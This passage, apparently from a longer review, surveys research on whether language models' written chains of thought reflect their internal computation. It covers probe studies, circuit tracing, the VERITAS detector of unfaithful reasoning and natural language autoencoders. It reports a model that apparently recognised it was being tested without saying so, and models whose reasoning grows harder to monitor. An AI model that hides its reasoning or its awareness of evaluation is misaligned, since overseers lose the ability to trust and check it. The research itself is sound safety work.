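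With reasoning mode off, only 1 to 3% of incorrect responses were likely from the beginning to reach the particular wrong answer they gave, compared with 12.4% with it on. Most mistakes therefore became likely only while the model was writing.

Another complication is that a model has to represent a word in order to write it. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) separated the model's next word from its final answer by using problems with several named candidates. They looked at correct responses in which the model mentioned a wrong candidate before answering. From the model's state just before that mention, one probe predicted the next name and another predicted the final answer. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, with the rate expected from guessing in brackets.

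| Model and task | Next name | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, invented puzzles | 96.6 (23.4) | 22.1 (18.6) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, invented puzzles | 86.7 (24.4) | 24.0 (19.2) |
| Qwen3.5-4B, Logical Deduction | 70.5 (21.1) | 16.6 (17.3) |

The probes could predict the next name the model would write but hardly anything about its eventual answer. In the invented puzzles, the probe predicted Qwen's final answer no better than chance sixteen tokens before the model first wrote it in the conclusion. One token before, the probe was right 85.7% of the time. A researcher who tested only that last position might conclude that the model had already reached its answer, when it was just about to write the name.

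This doesn't account for the early answers on MMLU-Redux. When Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions with a probe that read the whole chain so far, the probe recovered the final answer much better than the next name. The model, task and probe all differed from those in the main experiment, so they could not tell which difference reversed the result. Their attempt at a matched comparison failed because one of the probes did not train reliably.

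### Deduction with and without written steps

The invented puzzles include chains of rules, which makes them the closest of these tests to the Nell problem. Llama 3.1 8B got 17.8% right when it answered directly, no better than guessing, and 51.1% when it wrote out its reasoning. Qwen3.5-4B got 98.7% right with written reasoning, but a probe could not find the answer before the model started writing. The puzzles were only two steps deep, so the architecture should easily be able to solve them in a single pass, but these models apparently had not learned to. A failed probe can't prove that the answer was absent, but in Llama's case the direct answers also suggest that it was.

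On Logical Deduction, a BIG-Bench Hard task about putting objects in order, Qwen scored 58.0% when it answered directly and 85.0% with written reasoning. The model could do much of the work on this task internally.

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku could combine familiar facts without writing out the steps. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it answered "Austin", and a trace of its internal computation went from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento". The trace also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so both the two-step inference and a shortcut contributed to the answer. A written step such as "Dallas is in Texas" might therefore describe only part of what produced an answer.

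In another of their traces, the model had to put together the first letters of four words, which spelled "bomb". It found each letter separately, and no internal feature represented the whole word until the model had written it. Writing the word made it available to later computation, but the model still took a while to connect it with the request to make one.

There is less evidence on forward and backward reasoning. Lindsey and colleagues describe Claude as working backward in two cases, the invented cosine and a rhyming poem. Before starting the second line of the poem, the model activated features for possible last words, such as "rabbit", and these influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. They found such planning in about half the poems they studied. In both cases the model worked towards a chosen ending, which differs from backward chaining through rules. None of these experiments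 traced a model through a bottom-up and a top-down proof of the same statement, so they don't show whether a model that writes a proof backward also computes it backward. Tao's measurements of small models concern premise order, so they don't answer this question either.

### A detector based on internal states

Circuit tracing takes a lot of work for each prompt, so several groups are trying to detect unfaithful reasoning automatically. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, October 2026) introduced a detector called VERITAS. It feeds a question and a finished chain of thought into a model and records the activations at the ends of sentences and clauses. It then divides the chain into five parts and averages the activations for each part and layer.

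To learn what to look for, VERITAS uses questions that have both a faithful and an unfaithful chain. If h is the average activation, the difference for a given layer and part of the chain is

Δ = average over questions of (h for the faithful chain − h for the unfaithful chain).

A tool called the Jacobian lens translates this difference into words. It estimates how activity in one layer affects what the model writes later, which gives each word a direction in that layer. VERITAS picks the words whose directions best match Δ. For a new chain, it measures how strongly and where the activations match those words, and how the match changes across layers and over the course of the chain. A simple classifier then uses these measurements to make the decision.

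In faithful chains, the internal path and the visible wording followed more similar trends than in unfaithful ones, especially towards the end. The classifier uses only the internal path. The table gives its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on faithful and unfaithful chains. Guessing would score 50%.

| Test set | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| BonaFide (misleading hints) | 85.2 | 88.4 |
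| AQuA (algebra) | 76.5 | 72.0 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 71.9 | 68.8 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 76.8 | 77.3 |
| HLE-Bio (biomedicine) | 64.1 | 62.1 |

VERITAS averaged 74.9% with Qwen and 73.7% with Llama, about 9 points above the best alternative for each. On logic problems, its lead with Qwen was only 1 point.

These scores measure agreement with labels, and the labels come from the text. BonaFide contains chains that followed a misleading hint, and labels a chain faithful if it acknowledges the hint. A detector could do well by recognising the acknowledgement. Some of the words that best separated faithful from unfaithful chains on BonaFide, such as "text", "provided" and "statement", would fit this explanation. In the other four sets, expert annotators judged the chains. They agreed closely with one another, but they could not see the model's computation.

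The activations also come mostly from a different model than the one that wrote the chain. Ten models wrote the BonaFide chains and four wrote the rest, and VERITAS replayed them all through Qwen3-4B or Llama 3.1 8B. The detector therefore mainly measures how one model processes another's text. If the original model used a shortcut that didn't affect its wording, the replay can't reveal it.

Even if the labels were perfect, this accuracy would produce many false alarms. Suppose a detector is right 75% of the time on both kinds of chain, and 100 out of 1,000 chains are unfaithful. It flags 75 of the unfaithful chains and 225 of the faithful ones, so only a quarter of the chains it flags are unfaithful. The detector also did worse when Wang and colleagues trained it on one of the four annotated sets and tested it on another. It kept 88 to 90% of its score, but a drop from 72% to 64%, for example,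 would remove about a third of its advantage over guessing.

### How reliable the tools are now

The tools are still changing quickly. In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey reported in *Circuits Updates* that some text positions add so much noise to the Jacobian lens that they corrupt its averages. Their improved version mostly discards these positions, and it found the intermediate results that models use in their reasoning better than the original lens, which VERITAS used.

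A newer approach translates activations into ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct it from the description. Anthropic used the method to check Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model appeared to recognise that it was being tested but did not write this down. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward faithful descriptions, so a description, like a chain of thought, can be plausible and still miss what the network did. The researchers therefore checked their findings with independent methods.

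Two leading groups have moved away from trying to explain whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes this change at Google DeepMind. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a similar shift at Anthropic towards work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic already uses tools that translate activations into text in its production monitoring, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

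One reason for the shift is that written reasoning may be becoming less informative. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.
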